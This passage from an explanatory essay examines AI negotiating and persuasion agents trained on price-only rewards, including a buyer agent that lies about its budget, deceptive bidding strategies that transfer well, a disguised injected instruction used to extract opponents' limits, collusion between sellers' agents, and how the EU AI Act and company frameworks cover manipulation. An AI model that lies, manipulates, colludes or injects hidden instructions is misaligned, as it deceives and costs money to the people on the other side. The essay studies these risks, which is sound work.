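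That test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put Betley and colleagues' questions to the haggling buyer before and after its 60 training steps, and to a second buyer trained with a penalty for false claims about its budget. If only the first became misaligned, lying would be the likely cause. If both did, the drive for surplus would be a more likely cause. If neither did, the most alarming part of the safety argument would be much weaker for this kind of training.

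### Why rivals follow one another

Even a developer who dislikes these methods may feel obliged to use them. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger agent got its user better prices, but the advantage nearly disappeared when both sides had a stronger agent.

Following a rival is not prohibitively expensive either, because a company doesn't need to build one of the world's largest models to get a very good negotiator. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model to act as a seller that divides its attention among several products and several buyers. With a reward based only on the seller's surplus, the model matches or beats general-purpose models with more than a trillion parameters.

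Competition to bargain better mostly moves money around. It would be worse if it also made agents less honest, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ying and colleagues had agents develop a strategy in one bidding scenario and use it in nine new ones. Two models steered towards deception won every contest. Qwen, when steered towards honesty, won 67%, compared with 11–22% for agents that hadn't revised their strategies. Deceptive strategies therefore transferred better, but honest ones also helped. The client in these contests couldn't check anything. Competition can favour honesty when customers can complain and complaints reduce sales, as in Yang and colleagues' simulated market.

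### What its defenders can say

Defenders of this research can rightly point out that Pluribus and Cicero can't do anything outside their games, and that calling them dangerous because they were trained to win confuses the goal of training with what a system is able to do. This removes the most famous examples from the argument, but it doesn't cover a language model trained to haggle, since people can also ask that model for tax advice. It also doesn't settle the military case, where a planner could do all its damage within the task it was built for.

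A more troublesome reply is that general-purpose models already have much of the skill. GPT-5 negotiated better than business students, and Claude Opus 4.6 and other ordinary models were more persuasive than champion debaters, with a page of instructions and no special training. If the danger is that a machine can talk people into bad decisions, then purpose-built negotiators are the wrong systems to worry about.

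Special training adds something, as the trained cologne buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 shows. But a page of instructions can also turn an assistant into an opponent, which weakens the case that training is a distinct risk. A rule about how developers train models would therefore miss many of the systems that outmanoeuvre people. Training could change a model in ways that remain after someone deletes the instructions, but nobody has measured whether it does.

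Then there is self-defence. People with weak agents will lose money to shops, landlords and employers with strong ones, possibly without noticing.

This is a good argument for training agents to keep secrets, be patient and recognise tricks such as the disguised instruction that Inject+Voss used to extract opponents' limits, but not for training them to lie. An agent can decline to reveal a budget of $56 without claiming it is $30. Withholding information and lying are easy to tell apart in principle, but a reward based only on price doesn't distinguish between them.

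Finally, researchers need to measure a danger before they can manage it. Without the British experiments, they would mostly be guessing how far a chatbot can move people's opinions. Testing finished models isn't always enough, as Anthropic found when its pre-release audits gave no warning of severe misalignment. Training a model to misbehave lets researchers see how the problem develops and whether their tests would catch it.

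The argument is convincing up to a point, but it justifies some practices better than others. A team can measure persuasion without publishing the most persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts for this reason, whereas Zhu and colleagues committed to releasing the prompts that made weaker models better negotiators.

### Favouring cooperation

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed that AI researchers pay more attention to problems in which everyone can gain. They grouped the necessary skills into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions that support cooperation. Hammond and colleagues took up the same concern in 2025, as systems from different developers began to interact.

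Dafoe and colleagues recognised that the understanding an agent needs to find a good trade also shows it where the other side is weak. Better cooperation can also harm outsiders, for example when two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues count such collusion among the main dangers, alongside conflict and failures to coordinate.

Changing the reward looks like a way out. Let s₁ be the gain to the agent's user and s₂ the gain to the other side, and train the agent on

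R = s₁ + w × s₂

With w = 0, the agent maximises only its user's payoff, as most of the haggling models do. With w = −1, the negotiation becomes zero-sum, and with w = 1, the agent maximises the surplus.

Now suppose a lie about the budget moves an amount x from the other side to the user. The reward changes by

x − w × x = (1 − w) × x

Giving some weight to the other side therefore reduces the payoff from such a lie, but only a weight of w = 1 or more eliminates it. At w = 1, the price no longer affects the agent's choice. It would buy the second-hand machine from the first section as readily for 59 as for 41, so few buyers would want it to represent them.

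So a cooperative reward can't replace an honesty rule unless the agent stops bargaining on its user's behalf. Scoring honesty separately avoids this trade-off. An agent with w = 0 and a reliable penalty for false claims would bargain hard and truthfully, which is roughly what people expect of a good estate agent.

The distinction between cooperative and adversarial skills is more useful for deciding what to measure. Researchers can report the total surplus as well as the winner's share, as Tabacof and Joglekar did. The sellers' profits alone would not have shown how much of the money came at the buyers' expense.

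### What the rules cover

The broadest legal rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems with this effect as well as those with this objective, so it fits fairly well with a definition of deception that doesn't depend on what a program intends.

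The harm condition narrows the ban most. Overpaying by $5 for cologne or losing at poker or Diplomacy is not significant harm. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and those used exclusively for military purposes. The ban probably covers none of the eight cases as their builders ran them. It could cover commercial systems descended from three of them: a trading agent that deceives someone into a ruinous contract, a persuasive chatbot that talks people out of medical treatment, or an advertising model that learns to make dangerous claims because they increase sales.

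The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies at an earlier stage, to the companies that develop the models. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess and reduce four kinds of risk, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta declined.

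This covers the type of model that beat the students, haggled in Anthropic's office and out-persuaded the debaters. It has nothing to say about poker programs or Cicero, which are not general-purpose models. It also misses most of the purpose-built language models because they are too small. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of word fragments in the training text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama that El and Zou trained, which learned from about 15 trillion fragments, this gives

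6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

or about a fourteenth of the threshold.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Among the eight cases, the threshold could apply only to the Gemini models in the negotiation, trading and hidden-role experiments. Skill at Werewolf alone would not come close to meeting it, but might be a reason to examine a model more carefully.

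OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version had tracked it as one of four categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Under the revised framework, neither GPT-5's results against the students nor the persuasion experiments with GPT-5.4 would count towards a tracked capability level.

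This decision has some merit, because persuasion is hard to limit by withholding a model. Much of it is ordinary conversation, and the harm depends on who uses it and for what. But usage rules catch misuse after it starts, and they don't measure how persuasive the next model will be. Because OpenAI signed the European code, it still has to assess the models the code covers for harmful manipulation.

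The largest gap is in the coverage of small open models, such as the Llama that was made as persuasive as an older GPT-4o in the British experiments by using a reward model. The code's manipulation commitments do not apply to a model this small, and Google's and OpenAI's rules do not apply because it belongs to neither company. Of the four sets of rules, only the Article 5 ban could apply, and a regulator would first have to find the person using the model and show that significant harm was likely.
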